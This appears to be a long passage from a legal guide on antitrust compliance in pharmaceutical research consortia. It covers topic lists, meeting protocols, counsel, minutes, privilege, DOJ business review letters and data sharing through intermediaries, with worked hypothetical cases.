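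In the first case, six companies account for more than 90 per cent of private US research spending on Parkinson's disease, which has no effective treatment on the market. The companies agree to a ten-year joint search for biomarkers. They set up a separate body to hold the samples and data, and share the results with the public free of charge. Most scientists would consider this respectable, and the companies don't need to discuss prices or customers to do it.

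But before the agreement, each company was looking for its own biomarkers. Once they work together, each will probably spend less on independent research, and few companies remain outside to try something different. If the six also hold key patents, they could keep newcomers out. Contreras and Vertinsky conclude that the venture would probably create a significant risk to competition, which a court would have to weigh against the benefits of sharing costs and finding an answer sooner. They think the venture might well pass this test, but its early stage does not guarantee that it would. They suggest the companies could improve their position by licensing any blocking patents to others.

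Their lung cancer case is more troubling. Three biotechnology companies account for 75 per cent of industry spending on a biological treatment for a rare form of the disease. The companies share data from their failed trials and run joint studies to narrow the choice of approach, but they keep the results to themselves and leave out two smaller competitors. No independent body separates the joint work from each company's own drug development.

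Here the harm comes from the companies' plan to save money by pursuing fewer lines of research. Savings to the companies alone do not justify a loss of competition. Even if the chair enforced a perfect list of barred topics at every meeting, the harm would remain.

Before approving a topic list, a consortium's lawyer should ask who is taking part, how much of the field they represent, what research each member will still do alone, who can use the results, and when the project ends. Contreras and Vertinsky found that most drug industry collaborations organise their work into projects or phases of no more than five years. They warn that a collaboration of ten years or more might count as a merger.

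### Barring topics or permitting only named ones

A list of barred topics is easier to use than a list of permitted ones. It can fit on one slide and changes little from one project to the next. It also applies outside the meeting room, such as at dinner, where delegates may discuss too many things to list usefully.

Members may assume that anything missing from a list of prohibited subjects is safe to discuss. The drafter therefore has to foresee every sensitive subject, and those that matter most in research depend on the project. Enrolment figures may be harmless in a project on laboratory standards but highly revealing among companies testing rival drugs for the same disease. A general ban on "competitively sensitive information" in principle covers subjects the list omits, but scientists have to interpret it in the middle of a conversation.

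Under a permitted list, members may share only the listed categories of information, and anything else must be approved first. The antibody companies accepted this restriction when they promised to exchange only the three categories. A permitted list works well for planned data transfers, because staff can check each file against it before sending.

The categories have to be specific, however. The Deutsches Aktieninstitut's *Guidance on Antitrust Law*, from a German capital markets association, lets members discuss standards and best practices "that do not directly impact competition". Members still have to work out which practices those are. scienceindustries' *Competition law guidelines for associations* (2011), from a Swiss chemical and pharmaceutical association, have a practical layout, with "do" and "don't" in adjacent columns. But their first instruction is to limit agendas to topics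 that competition law permits, and members would consult the list to find out which topics those are.

A permitted list can also discourage useful science. Researchers often discover what they need to discuss only after they start talking. If an unexpected result falls outside the approved categories and the lawyer takes three weeks to reply, the researchers may stop pursuing it. How often this happens is unknown. Contreras and Vertinsky quote a 2010 Institute of Medicine report that says concerns about antitrust law, among other things, "can inhibit pre-competitive collaborations", but that is an opinion rather than a measurement.

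The risk is greater if the list sorts topics by stage of research. In another of Contreras and Vertinsky's cases, two companies hold 55 per cent of the market for drugs against a new strain of influenza, while a third company has the only version approved for children. The first two combine confidential research data to develop a children's version. They are well past early research, yet the venture would probably increase competition because it would challenge the third company's monopoly. A rule that allowed members to discuss only early-stage work would prevent it.

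Most consortia would do best to use both lists for different purposes. Each project would have its own permitted list for data and technical exchanges, and a named lawyer could add categories quickly. One short list of barred topics would cover everything else members say to one another, including outside meetings.

To draft the rules on what members may discuss, the project's scientists first write down the question they want to answer and the information they need for it. The consortium's lawyer then asks each company separately which of its current decisions would interest the other members. The companies should not do this together, since they would reveal the sensitive subjects while listing them. If the scientists need information that bears on one of those decisions, the lawyer looks for a form of it that meets the scientific need and reveals less. In the National Cooperative Research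 and Production Act, the U.S. Congress applied a similar test of need to exchanges of information about costs.

The table gives possible wording for the subjects that standard lists tend to miss, and for costs.

| Subject | Members may not discuss | Members may discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | A company's unannounced choice or ranking of targets | Published evidence linking a target to the disease |
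| Trial timing | Unpublished start dates, enrolment figures or dates for results | Dates in a public registry; the joint study's own timetable |
| Stopped programmes | Unannounced decisions to pause, reduce or end a programme | Failures that the company has already made public |
| Capacity | A company's total or spare capacity | Capacity that it has decided alone to offer the joint project |
| Costs | What a member pays its suppliers or trial sites | The joint project's own budget |

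Some information is hard to classify as permitted or prohibited. Contreras and Vertinsky admit that the line between general knowledge about a disease and information about a particular drug is unclear in practice. They suggest that a consortium may need to keep people who work on a company's own competing programme out of the shared research. Delegates who don't know a competing drug's trial dates can't reveal them. But the people working on competing drugs often know the disease best, so a small company may have no one else to send.

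### Ten remarks at a biomarker meeting

Suppose six drug companies are jointly testing whether a blood protein can measure liver scarring, and each has its own drug for the same liver disease in clinical trials. University scientists and FDA staff also attend the project's meetings, as does an official from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes. FNIH (2020) lists the agency as a partner in the Biomarkers Consortium. The project's list of permitted topics covers laboratory methods, published results and the design of the joint study.

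| Remark | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Readings drift if samples stay at room temperature for over two hours." | Permitted | Members need this to make the test reliable, and it reveals nothing about a company's drug. |
| "In our published phase II paper, the protein fell by a third." | Permitted | Anyone can read the paper. The speaker should not add unpublished details. |
| "The joint study needs 40 more patients with severe scarring." | Permitted | The members run this study together and have to agree on its size. |
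| "We've moved our next liver drug to a different target." | Barred | Rivals could follow the company or drop their own work on that target. |
| "Our phase III trial will finish enrolling in June." | Barred | Unless the date is already public, rivals learn how long they have before a competing drug arrives. |
| "We're ending our liver programme next month." | Barred | Rivals could end or slow their own programmes before the public knows. |
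| "Let's all wait for these results before starting new trials." | Barred | This is a proposal to delay competing research together. |
| "The test gives false readings in patients on our new drug." | Ask counsel first | The project needs to know about the error, but the remark reveals unpublished facts about a drug. |
| "Our laboratory has room to run the samples this autumn." | Ask counsel first | The offer helps the project, but it may reveal that the company's other work has slowed. |
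| "What evidence would Medicare want before it paid for this test?" | Ask counsel first | Members can discuss evidence with officials, but the answer could lead to talk of prices. |

The proposal to wait is the most serious remark in the table, although the speaker discloses nothing confidential. Each company may decide on its own to wait, but a joint decision to wait would be an agreement that a claimant could challenge under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

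Permitted remarks can lead to barred ones. After a comment about sample temperature, for example, someone may ask which trial the samples came from and how many patients have joined it. The chair has to listen to the follow-up questions as well as the opening remark.

Counsel could apply the antibody letter's approach to the offer of laboratory space. The company would decide privately how many samples it could process and tell the project only that number, without explaining why the space was free or what else the laboratory was doing.

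The false readings are harder to handle because the scientists cannot correct the test without knowing what interferes with it. Counsel might let the company describe the chemical property responsible without naming the drug or its trial. If only one company has a drug with that property, the other members will guess which drug it is, so it may be better to send the details to consortium staff. If the error could put patients at risk, the company should immediately report it to regulators and the doctors running its trial, whatever the consortium's lawyer decides about the meeting.

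## Running a meeting: agenda, attendance, counsel and minutes

A meeting protocol sets out who applies the topic lists while scientists are talking, what that person can read beforehand and what written record remains afterwards. Drug research consortia rarely publish their protocols, so most public advice comes from lawyers who work with trade associations. *Keys to Compliance* (Bester and Macy, 2019), an article in an American Bar Association newsletter, describes the usual sequence. A lawyer screens the agenda, someone reads or hands out an antitrust statement at the start, a named leader keeps the discussion to the agenda, and someone takes minutes.

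### The agenda

The agenda is the easiest place to prevent an improper exchange, because a lawyer can strike out an item before anyone speaks. Items have to be specific enough for counsel to judge. "Update on kidney studies" is too vague, and a better item would be "Compare three laboratories' repeat readings of the joint study's samples". A good item names the decision the group has to make, the person leading the discussion and the relevant papers, and notes any related subject that members must leave out.

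Counsel should read the slides too, because a chart label or footer may contain risky details, such as the name of an unannounced trial or the number of patients enrolled so far.

In a workable timetable, the project manager drafts the agenda two weeks before the meeting, counsel reviews it with the slides, and staff send everything out one week before. This gives members' own lawyers time to object. Bester and Macy advise these lawyers to raise concerns with the association beforehand rather than let a delegate take part in a risky discussion.

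Counsel's review of the agenda takes an hour or two and causes some delay. If a laboratory finds a fault in the test two days before the meeting, the scientists will want to discuss it. The protocol should let counsel clear late items by phone, or people will raise them under "any other business" without review.

An agenda item such as "company updates" can make legal review of the agenda pointless, since nobody knows beforehand what members will say. Review is also of little use if the lawyer approves item titles without seeing the slides. *Participation in Trade Associations and Political Activities*, a chapter on how companies should check their memberships, includes the question "Do lawyers review agendas and participate in meetings?" Most consortia could probably answer yes, so it would be more revealing to ask which item counsel last changed or removed, and why.

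### Attendance

Sharing information at a meeting carries less antitrust risk if the delegates have no say in their company's prices or trials. A consortium that needs advice on a laboratory test should ask for the toxicologist who runs it, not the vice-president who decides which drugs go forward. Decisions then take longer, because the toxicologist may need the vice-president's approval.

Substitutes need the same check. If the toxicologist falls ill and the head of her company's kidney programme takes her place, the antitrust risk rises sharply, even though the same eight companies are in the room.

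The attendance list should give each person's name, employer and job, with the times of late arrivals and early departures, so that it shows who heard each discussion. This is harder in online meetings, because people join from unlabelled phone numbers or listen off camera beside a colleague. The host should ask every unidentified caller for a name before the discussion starts. If staff copy the list from the invitations, it may place someone at a discussion they missed, which is worse than having no list.

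According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Antitrust Pitfalls Awaiting Trade Association Members*, antitrust authorities use any grand jury subpoena or civil investigative demand to ask which trade associations the target belongs to and when those associations met. An accurate attendance list can clear a delegate who was not at a meeting.

### Which lawyer, and at which meetings

A consortium can use a lawyer on its own staff, hire an outside firm or rely on its members' lawyers. The main difference is whom each lawyer represents.

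| Lawyer | Client | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium's staff lawyer | The consortium | Knows the projects and is available at short notice | May not specialise in antitrust; may hesitate to confront members who fund the job |
| Outside counsel | Usually the consortium | Can bring specialist knowledge and more distance from the members | Costs more per meeting and may not follow the science |
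| Each member's lawyer | One company | Knows which facts that company treats as sensitive | Hears rivals' remarks too, and has no responsibility for the meeting as a whole |

None of the three is fully independent, because members' money pays for them all. A consortium can partly protect its counsel by having the lawyer report to board members from universities or patient groups, and by requiring a vote of the full board to dismiss the lawyer. A firm that also acts as secretariat, as at the IQ Consortium, knows the work well, but it may have to report on its own arrangements if a meeting goes wrong.

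When choosing counsel for a meeting, knowledge of antitrust law matters more than seniority. *An Antitrust Primer for Attending Trade Association Meetings and Assessing Antitrust Compliance* was written because lawyers from other fields often attend association meetings and end up handling antitrust compliance. A patent lawyer might understand a discussion of a protein but miss the antitrust significance of an enrolment date.

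Members' lawyers are most useful before the meeting. Bester and Macy suggest that these lawyers give delegates one or two pages on risky topics and what to do if one comes up. Some companies put the main points on a notecard or text them to delegates on their way to the meeting.

Many associations, the same article reports, require their antitrust lawyer to attend every meeting. For a large research consortium this is expensive. If each of the IQ Consortium's 90 or so working groups met for two hours a month, a lawyer would spend about 2,160 hours a year in meetings, more than a full-time job before any preparation. A consortium of that size could require counsel at a smaller set of meetings:

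- the first meeting of a project;
- any meeting where members with rival drugs in trials will discuss unpublished data;
- any meeting on costs, trial sites or capacity;
- gatherings that last more than a day;
- the next meeting after a breach.

Counsel could stay on call for the rest. The drawback is that somebody has to predict which meetings will be risky.

If counsel can only advise, they have to persuade the chair to step in while a delegate keeps talking. It is safer to give counsel written authority to pause any discussion immediately, and to let the chair resume it only in a form that counsel accepts. A mistaken pause wastes a few minutes, but frequent mistaken pauses may lead scientists to stop raising difficult results or start discussing them privately.

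Counsel's attendance is only a formality if the lawyer spends the meeting answering email. The minutes will look the same as if counsel had listened closely and had no reason to speak.

### From the opening reminder to dinner

Winston & Strawn's *A Reminder to Trade Associations to Tread Carefully* advises associations to refer to their antitrust policy at every meeting. A reminder takes little time and may prevent a careless remark. It probably helps more by making it normal to interrupt, since a junior scientist who objects to a senior one is only applying a rule that everyone has just heard. It also documents that members knew the rule, which will count against any delegate who then breaks it.

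Antitrust reminders lose their effect when the chair reads the same paragraph about prices each month while people are still taking their seats. The chair should add a sentence naming the item on that day's agenda most likely to lead someone to discuss a company's own drug.

During the discussion, the chair should notice when a question moves from the joint study to a member's own work. A chair from a member company has a competitor's interest in the answer, so consortium staff or a university scientist may be a better choice. In online meetings, someone should also watch the chat, where a delegate can post a clinical trial date unnoticed. If a new subject comes up, the chair can note it for counsel and move on, and members can take it up at the next meeting.

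Breaks and dinners are harder to control than formal sessions, and Bester and Macy warn that enforcers expect violations to occur there. A lawyer can't monitor every conversation, and informal conversation is also how researchers from different companies come to trust one another's data. A consortium can shorten its meetings, skip the hosted dinner when rivals with late-stage drugs attend, and repeat the main rule before each break. A line in the policy about "informal contacts" does little by itself to reduce the risk.

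### Does a lawyer's presence make the discussion privileged?

In US law, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of obtaining or giving legal advice. Companies comparing laboratory readings are not seeking legal advice, so a claimant can demand evidence of what they said even if a lawyer sat through the whole meeting. Copying counsel on an email or printing "privileged" at the top of the minutes does not change this.

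A delegate who asks counsel during a meeting, "May I describe a side effect?" is seeking legal advice in front of rivals, so the exchange may not be privileged. Companies sometimes rely on the common-interest doctrine, which lets separate parties with a shared legal interest exchange legal advice without losing privilege. Courts disagree about its scope. New York's highest court held in *Ambac v. Countrywide* (2016) that the parties must face pending or reasonably anticipated litigation. A shared scientific goal is unlikely to be enough, and the argument is weaker still if a university statistician and an FDA scientist are listening.

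Counsel should therefore take such questions outside the meeting. Even there, the delegate needs to know whom the lawyer represents. If the consortium is the client, the privilege normally belongs to the consortium, which may later waive it. Members can also gain some of a client's protections without hiring the lawyer. In *Westinghouse v. Kerr-McGee* (1978), oil companies had given confidential information to their trade association's law firm, and a federal appeals court held that the firm could not act against them for another client. Consortium counsel should tell members in writing whether they are clients too.

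Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). If a delegate told rivals when a trial would end, a claimant can ask each of them about it under oath, even if they later discussed it with their lawyers. Privilege is narrower in European Commission competition investigations, where it does not protect advice from a company's employed lawyers, a rule the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010). Companies that expect such an investigation should take sensitive advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe.

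### Minutes

Minutes that only list actions are a poor defence. Under the rule of reason, a consortium may have to explain why its members needed to discuss something, and the scientific reason will be more convincing in a document written at the time than in testimony years later. Some lawyers still prefer minutes to be as short as possible because a court may read them.

| Include | Leave out |
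|---|---|
| Who attended, with arrivals and departures | Word-for-word remarks |
| The opening reminder and who gave it | Unpublished facts about a company's own drugs |
| The question under each item and the papers used | The content of legal advice |
| The decision and the scientific reason for it | Jokes and guesses about rivals' plans |
| Any interruption, and what the group did next | Blanket assurances that no antitrust issue arose |

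Good minutes can rebut a false inference of collusion. If three members delay their kidney drugs a few months after a meeting, a claimant may argue that they agreed to the delays there. Minutes showing two hours of work on laboratory methods give a different account of the meeting. They can also help to show that the discussion fell within the project that the consortium notified to the agencies, which matters for the cap on damages.

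Notes, emails and other records of association activities become plaintiffs' exhibits in many antitrust cases, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. A vague phrase such as "members discussed trial timing" could be damaging even if it referred to the joint study's timetable.

Clean minutes don't prove that a meeting was lawful. Companies that used a meeting to collude would probably keep clean minutes too, so a court will compare the minutes with emails, notes and what the companies did afterwards. McDonald Hopkins' *Safeguards to ensure antitrust compliance at trade association meetings* warns that regulators or courts may treat association meetings as a "cover" for collusion. It cites *Carrier v. Outokumpu* (2012), in which a federal appeals court, ruling on the complaint rather than the evidence, allowed a suit over an alleged copper-tubing cartel to proceed.

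The minute-taker should finish a draft within a day or two. US courts can admit routine business records that someone with knowledge of the events made close to the time, but minutes written after a complaint arrives may be inadmissible and would persuade few people even if admitted. Counsel checks that the draft is accurate and doesn't disclose confidential information. Removing an event because it is embarrassing would make the minutes misleading. Members then correct any remaining errors at the next meeting, and the Association for Molecular Pathology expressly permits discussion of past minutes for this purpose.

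Delegates' notebooks, chat logs and automatic transcripts may contradict the official minutes. The protocol should specify whether anyone may record the meeting, and the host should switch off automatic transcription unless counsel has approved it.

The consortium also needs a written retention schedule. Private claimants in the United States generally have four years to sue, and prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, but concealment or continuing conduct can extend these periods. Keeping final minutes for the life of the project and seven years afterwards would cover most cases. Staff can routinely delete superseded drafts, but they must stop as soon as they reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

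### When public officials attend

When a public official attends a meeting, the antitrust risk depends heavily on the official's role, as the DOJ's April 2020 letters to medical distributors show. Members may wrongly assume that the official's presence alone prevents anything improper.

Hospitals were short of masks, gowns and gloves, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Health and Human Services had asked the large distributors for help. In McKesson's *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020), five competing distributors asked the Department of Justice (DOJ) to confirm that their joint work was lawful. They would work directly with the agencies, but said they also needed calls and email chains without officials because the crisis was moving fast. They said the DOJ's antitrust lawyers were welcome to join their dealings with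 the agencies.

Delrahim (2020), in *McKesson Corporation, Owens & Minor, Inc., Cardinal Health, Inc., Medline Industries, Inc*, replied five days later that the DOJ did not currently intend to challenge the plan. Agencies directed and attended most of the joint work. DOJ antitrust lawyers regularly took part in meetings, so Delrahim could compare the companies' account with what his own staff had seen. The DOJ had less firsthand information for checking the July antibody plan, which, as Faegre Drinker's *DOJ Provides Further Guidance to Competitor Collaborations Related to COVID19 Response* notes, did not involve direct government collaboration.

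The companies' legal position depended on how closely an agency controlled them:

- Courts have extended the government's antitrust immunity to companies when an agreement with a federal agency, or a clearly defined federal policy, compels their joint conduct and an agency supervises it. Delrahim put deliveries to places chosen by FEMA in this category.
- When the companies acted at an agency's request, for example to find new suppliers, he relied on the benefits in an emergency, which he thought outweighed any hypothetical harm.
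- When no official took part, the letter covered only what the companies needed to do to carry out FEMA's directions, subject to six commitments.

The companies promised to collaborate only in support of government policy, and not to use the work to raise prices or reduce output or quality. If an agency asked for competitively sensitive information, they would make all reasonable efforts to give it to that agency alone. They would stop collaborating when the agencies no longer needed them, formally dissolve the collaboration and notify the DOJ, and work with the DOJ to sequester sensitive material. Delrahim presented these commitments as safeguards for when officials were absent, but the companies agreed to follow them at all times. None of the six commitments concerns agendas, company lawyers or minutes.

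The companies' request did not include a general promise to keep sensitive information from one another, and it did not mention formal dissolution or sequestering material. These terms first appear in the DOJ's reply, which suggests that the DOJ asked for them. Ten days later, Chou (2020), in *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter*, offered all six on behalf of a sixth distributor, AmerisourceBergen.

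*AmerisourceBergen Corporation Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (Delrahim, 2020), the reply to that request, shows more clearly what competitors could discuss alone. For example, they could agree on data fields, but not their contents, and interpret an FDA emergency authorisation. AmerisourceBergen expected any discussion of its answers to FEMA's data requests to stay general and to take place only where FEMA was "both present and participating". A consortium could borrow that wording, which would exclude discussions where an official has dialled in but muted the line.

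Even if the companies dissolved the collaboration as promised, their executives would still know one another. Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Clears Big U.S. PPE Distributors to Cooperate* (2020) questioned whether companies in concentrated markets would find it easier to coordinate after the crisis.

FDA and NIH staff usually attend research consortia for the science. They do not direct the companies as FEMA did, and neither agency enforces antitrust law. An FDA reviewer who sees enrolment dates in confidential files every week might not notice when a company discloses one to its rivals. Her presence alone does not give members antitrust immunity.

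Two older DOJ reviews are closer to this kind of work. In 2008 the CEO Roundtable on Cancer, a nonprofit, and the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, proposed model clauses for clinical-trial contracts. According to the summary in the DOJ's *Business Reviews*, the department cleared the clauses because they set no prices or rates and each party would decide alone whether to use them. The summary does not list the institute's involvement as a reason. In 1993 the DOJ reviewed a working group formed at the health department's request to develop tests for smokeless tobacco. Delrahim cited it as a collaboration that could be lawful without immunity, because it would help produce a standard test.

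The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects members' freedom to petition the government together, so they can jointly ask the FDA to accept a biomarker. It would not excuse members who exchanged launch dates while drafting the request. When officials attend meetings, papers they take back to their agencies may become subject to freedom-of-information requests, although confidential commercial information has some protection. The protocol should state that officials attend as scientists, and counsel should not treat their presence as a safeguard.

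### An invented meeting

The following meeting is invented. Eight drug companies are testing whether a protein in urine gives early warning of kidney damage. Each sends one toxicologist. A university scientist chairs, and a statistician, a project manager, an FDA scientist and the consortium's outside counsel also attend. Counsel has reviewed the agenda and slides.

| Time | Item | Purpose | Outside the item |
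|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 1. Attendance and reminder | Confirm who is present | |
| 10.05 | 2. Laboratory readings | Decide whether three laboratories' results agree closely enough | Which company supplied which samples |
| 10.35 | 3. Warning threshold | Choose the rise in protein that will count as a warning in the joint study | Members' own unpublished trials |
| 11.10 | Break | | Company business |
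| 11.20 | 4. Questions for the FDA | Agree what to ask about the evidence needed to accept the marker | Members' own drug applications |
| 11.45 | 5. Decisions and actions | Read back decisions and assign tasks; close at 12.00 | New subjects |

The chair opens with these words:

> "Your companies compete, so please keep to the joint study and published work. Don't discuss your own unpublished trials, including results, doses, dates or whether a trial is continuing. We're most likely to slip on item 3, because the easiest way to argue about a threshold is to mention your own patients. If you think you need to, speak to counsel outside first. She can stop any of us, including me. Our FDA colleague is here for the science and isn't checking what we say. These rules also apply during coffee breaks."

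Under item 3, the group compares a threshold of 1.5 times a patient's starting level with one of twice that level. At 10.50 one toxicologist objects to the lower figure. "We'd flag a third of the patients on our higher dose," he says, "which is why we've pushed back the…" Counsel interrupts: "Please stop there. That's your own trial. Can you make the point from published data?" He can't, so the chair asks whether the group could answer the question with the joint study's data, and the statistician offers to test both thresholds.

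Counsel was too late to prevent the whole disclosure. Seven rivals now know that the higher dose may affect the kidneys, and they can guess that something has slipped. She will have to speak to each company after the meeting. The minute reads:

> "Item 3. The group considered thresholds of 1.5 and 2 times a patient's starting level. A lower threshold may detect damage earlier but produce more false warnings. At 10.50 a participant disclosed unpublished information about a company's own trial and began to mention its timing. Counsel stopped the discussion, and it did not resume. Counsel will contact each company separately. The statistician will test both thresholds on the joint study's data and report at the next meeting."

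The minute omits the company, the dose and the proportion of patients, because including them would disclose them to everyone who reads the minutes. Counsel records those details in a separate note of legal advice to the consortium. The note may be privileged, but that would not make the toxicologist's remark privileged. A minute stating that nobody disclosed sensitive information would be false, and everyone in the room could contradict it.

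## Sharing data through an intermediary

In the hypothetical kidney meeting, counsel interrupted only after seven companies had heard about a rival's trial. A consortium can prevent some disclosures by sending company data to an intermediary, a person or body outside the competing firms that collects the data and passes on only redacted or combined results. This works for contracts, trial records and cost figures that a project needs in bulk, but a toxicologist arguing from memory in a meeting could still disclose company data.

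Suppose six drug companies want to know the usual price of an MRI scan in a clinical trial so they can budget for a joint study. They could use any of these safeguards, but most projects need several.

| Safeguard | In the scan project | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside collection | A consultant receives the invoices, and no company sees another's | The consultant holds everyone's data and may leak or misuse them |
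| Redaction | Each company removes the names of the company, hospital and drug | An unusual type of scan may identify the trial |
| Combining | The consultant reports only an average | One large buyer may dominate the average |
| Delay | The consultant waits until the prices are old | Hospitals may still charge the same prices under long contracts |
| Separation of staff | Only employees who don't buy scans or plan competing trials see the report | Employees talk to colleagues and change jobs |
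| Publication | Hospitals and smaller drug companies can read the report too | Rivals read it as well |

Publishing a report lets outsiders benefit from it, but rivals can read it too. A report that named companies and gave current prices would help competitors monitor one another. A consortium should therefore publish the finished result after the other safeguards have removed any information rivals could use.

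### The 2008 clinical trial contract project

Before a hospital can enrol patients in a company's cancer trial, the two sides must agree on patents, publication, compensation for injured patients and much else. One study found that contract and grant review took a median of 78.5 days, compared with 47 for ethics review. In 2008, the CEO Roundtable on Cancer and the National Cancer Institute (NCI) proposed model clauses to give both sides a starting point.

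Eleven companies took part, including AstraZeneca, Novartis and Pfizer, alongside 16 cancer centres and five networks of trial researchers. To write useful clauses, someone had to compare the contracts these organisations actually signed. Leibenluft (2008), in *Request for Business Review Letter*, explained to the DOJ on the Roundtable's behalf how the project would do this without showing the companies one another's terms:

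1. The participants sent their contracts to the NCI. By April 2008 it had 64, of which 38 were templates and 26 were final contracts without prices or any information that could identify the parties.
2. The NCI passed them to the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre that may work only for the federal government. Nobody at either body who had access to the contracts was negotiating trial agreements at the time.
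3. The policy institute and outside lawyers compared the terms. The participants' own legal and business staff helped to choose which clauses to standardise, and the lawyers checked that none concerned price.
4. The policy institute drafted options and asked the participants to comment. Where practice varied too much, it could offer alternative clauses or none.
5. The NCI and the companies would publicise the result, and each company or hospital would decide for itself whether to use it.

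Removing prices was necessary but would not have been enough. A rival or hospital that could match a company's template to its final contract would see both what the company asked for and what it accepted, and so learn how far it would compromise on patents or publication. Removing the parties' names made the documents harder to match. The documents also went only to people who negotiated no trials, so anyone who did match them had little use for the information.

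The choice of subject also reduced the risk, because the project did not address research institutions' prices, their ability to recruit patients or the quality of their investigators. Leibenluft told the DOJ that these were companies' main reasons for choosing an institution.

The DOJ replied on 17 September 2008 that it did not intend to challenge the plan. Its press release, *Justice Department Will Not Oppose CEO Roundtable on Cancer's Proposal* (2008), gives the two reasons noted earlier, the absence of prices and each party's freedom to decide. It does not mention redaction or the policy institute, but the plan already included both, so the omission does not show that the DOJ would have cleared the project without them. A month later the DOJ cleared a patent pool for radio tags. Its *Digest of Business Reviews, 2008-2015* lists among that pool's safeguards that members would see only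 combined information about licensees.

By December the project had analysed 78 contracts, 49 of them redacted final agreements and 29 templates. Doroshow (2008) reported in *Standardization/Harmonization of Clinical Trial Agreement Terms*, a presentation to NCI advisers, that the analysts had identified 45 concepts in seven types of clause. More than 67 per cent of the final agreements converged on the vast majority of these concepts, although hospitals and companies had been spending months on negotiations.

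Even a combined result like this can affect competition. One model clause gave a company 30 days to review a paper before the hospital published it, and a further 60-day delay if the company wanted to apply for patents. A hospital that had been insisting on a shorter delay would learn that most others had accepted these terms. The benefit was a faster start for trials, but forecasts of how much faster were rough. *Initiative to Speed Clinical Trial Negotiations Moves Forward*, an article in the NCI's bulletin, reported in October that Doroshow expected to save up to three months. In December he spoke of cutting the time from as many as 300 days to as few as 30.

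The intermediary protected the contracts, but the participants still had to discuss the draft clauses, which took what Doroshow called "an enormous number of conference calls". His presentation said that companies and cancer centres should not discuss their negotiating strategies, the language they would use in a particular contract, or other competitively sensitive terms. Keeping to those limits depended on the callers' restraint and on guidance from counsel.

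Keeping use of the clauses voluntary was also harder than it sounds. *Trials Could Start Earlier If Model Contract Language Adopted* (Goldberg, 2008) reported that the NCI's director told the same advisers that the institute could neither enforce the clauses nor offer incentives to use them. One adviser, the head of a biotechnology company, then suggested that companies announce they would "preferentially work with institutions" that adopted the language. A company could probably adopt that policy on its own. If the eleven had agreed on it, hospitals would have had much less freedom to refuse, and the DOJ's second reason for clearing the project would no longer have held.

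According to *Common Language for Clinical Trial Contracts*, the NCI put the template on its website for anyone to use for free. Small companies and hospitals without specialist lawyers perhaps had the most to gain from it.

### The former rule of thumb for surveys

The contract project combined words. For figures, US companies had a numerical rule for almost 30 years. It came from the health care policy statements that the DOJ and the FTC first issued in 1993 and revised in 1996. The agencies promised not to challenge a written survey of health care prices or wages, absent extraordinary circumstances, if it met these conditions:

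- A third party managed the survey. This could be a consultant, university, government agency, purchaser or trade association.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic.
- No provider's data made up more than 25 per cent of a statistic by weight.
- Nobody receiving the results could work out what a particular provider charged or paid.

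A survey that missed one of these conditions was not automatically illegal, though the agencies considered exchanges of future prices very likely to be anticompetitive. The rule was written for hospitals and doctors, but *To Share or Not to Share* (Vote, Lange and colleagues, 2023) notes that the agencies had extended the framework to other industries.

Under the rule, each of the six companies would have told a consultant in August what it paid for MRI scans between January and March. The consultant would have reported an average price, weighted by the number of scans.

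| Company | Pool 1: scans | Pool 1: share | Pool 2: scans | Pool 2: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20% | 400 | 40% |
| B | 200 | 20% | 200 | 20% |
| C | 200 | 20% | 150 | 15% |
| D | 200 | 20% | 100 | 10% |
| E | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| F | 100 | 10% | 50 | 5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |

Pool 1 passes the numerical tests. Pool 2 fails because company A accounts for 40 per cent of the scans. If A pays $100 more per scan, the average in pool 2 rises by $40, compared with $20 in pool 1. The changes rivals see in pool 2's average from one report to the next would largely reflect changes in what A pays.

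The consultant could fix pool 2 by giving each company equal weight, which cuts A's share to about 17 per cent. TransCelerate took a similar precaution in its project on quality tolerance limits, the thresholds at which a company investigates a possible problem in a trial. Member companies submitted past figures without trial names to an independent consultant, who balanced the data so that no single company dominated the results, according to *Historical Benchmarks for Quality Tolerance Limits Parameters in Clinical Trials*.

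Two reports can each pass the numerical tests and still reveal one company's figures when compared. Suppose the consultant reports an average of $1,000 for the 1,000 scans in pool 1. Company F then withdraws its data, and the consultant issues a corrected average of $1,020 for the remaining 900. Five companies are left, none above 25 per cent, so the corrected average still passes. But the total has fallen from $1,000,000 to $918,000, so F must have paid $82,000 for its 100 scans, or $820 each. This breaches the last condition, that nobody could identify a participant's figures, but a consultant who checked only the numbers would miss it. An intermediary should compare each new report with the earlier ones before releasing it.

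### Why the agencies withdrew the rule

The DOJ withdrew the health care statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July by a vote of three to none. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements* called them "overly permissive" on information sharing. Mekki (2023), in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Doha Mekki of the Antitrust Division Delivers*, a speech that announced the change, gave a reason for distrusting each part of the rule:

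- An exchange through an intermediary can harm competition as much as a direct one, and sometimes more.
- Machine learning and pricing algorithms can make data more than three months old valuable to a competitor.
- Five contributors are no guarantee, especially if together they hold a large share of the market.

In support, Mekki cited a settlement the DOJ proposed in 2022 with three poultry processors and the consultancy through which they had allegedly shared wage data. The DOJ alleged that at least 15 processors had taken part over the years, three times the old minimum. The settlement would ban the consultancy and its president from the industry, so an intermediary has its own reasons to be careful. Mekki also cited *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), in which a federal appeals court let a claim proceed against 14 oil and petrochemical companies that had exchanged pay data, partly because they could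 allegedly work out each other's pay from the averages.

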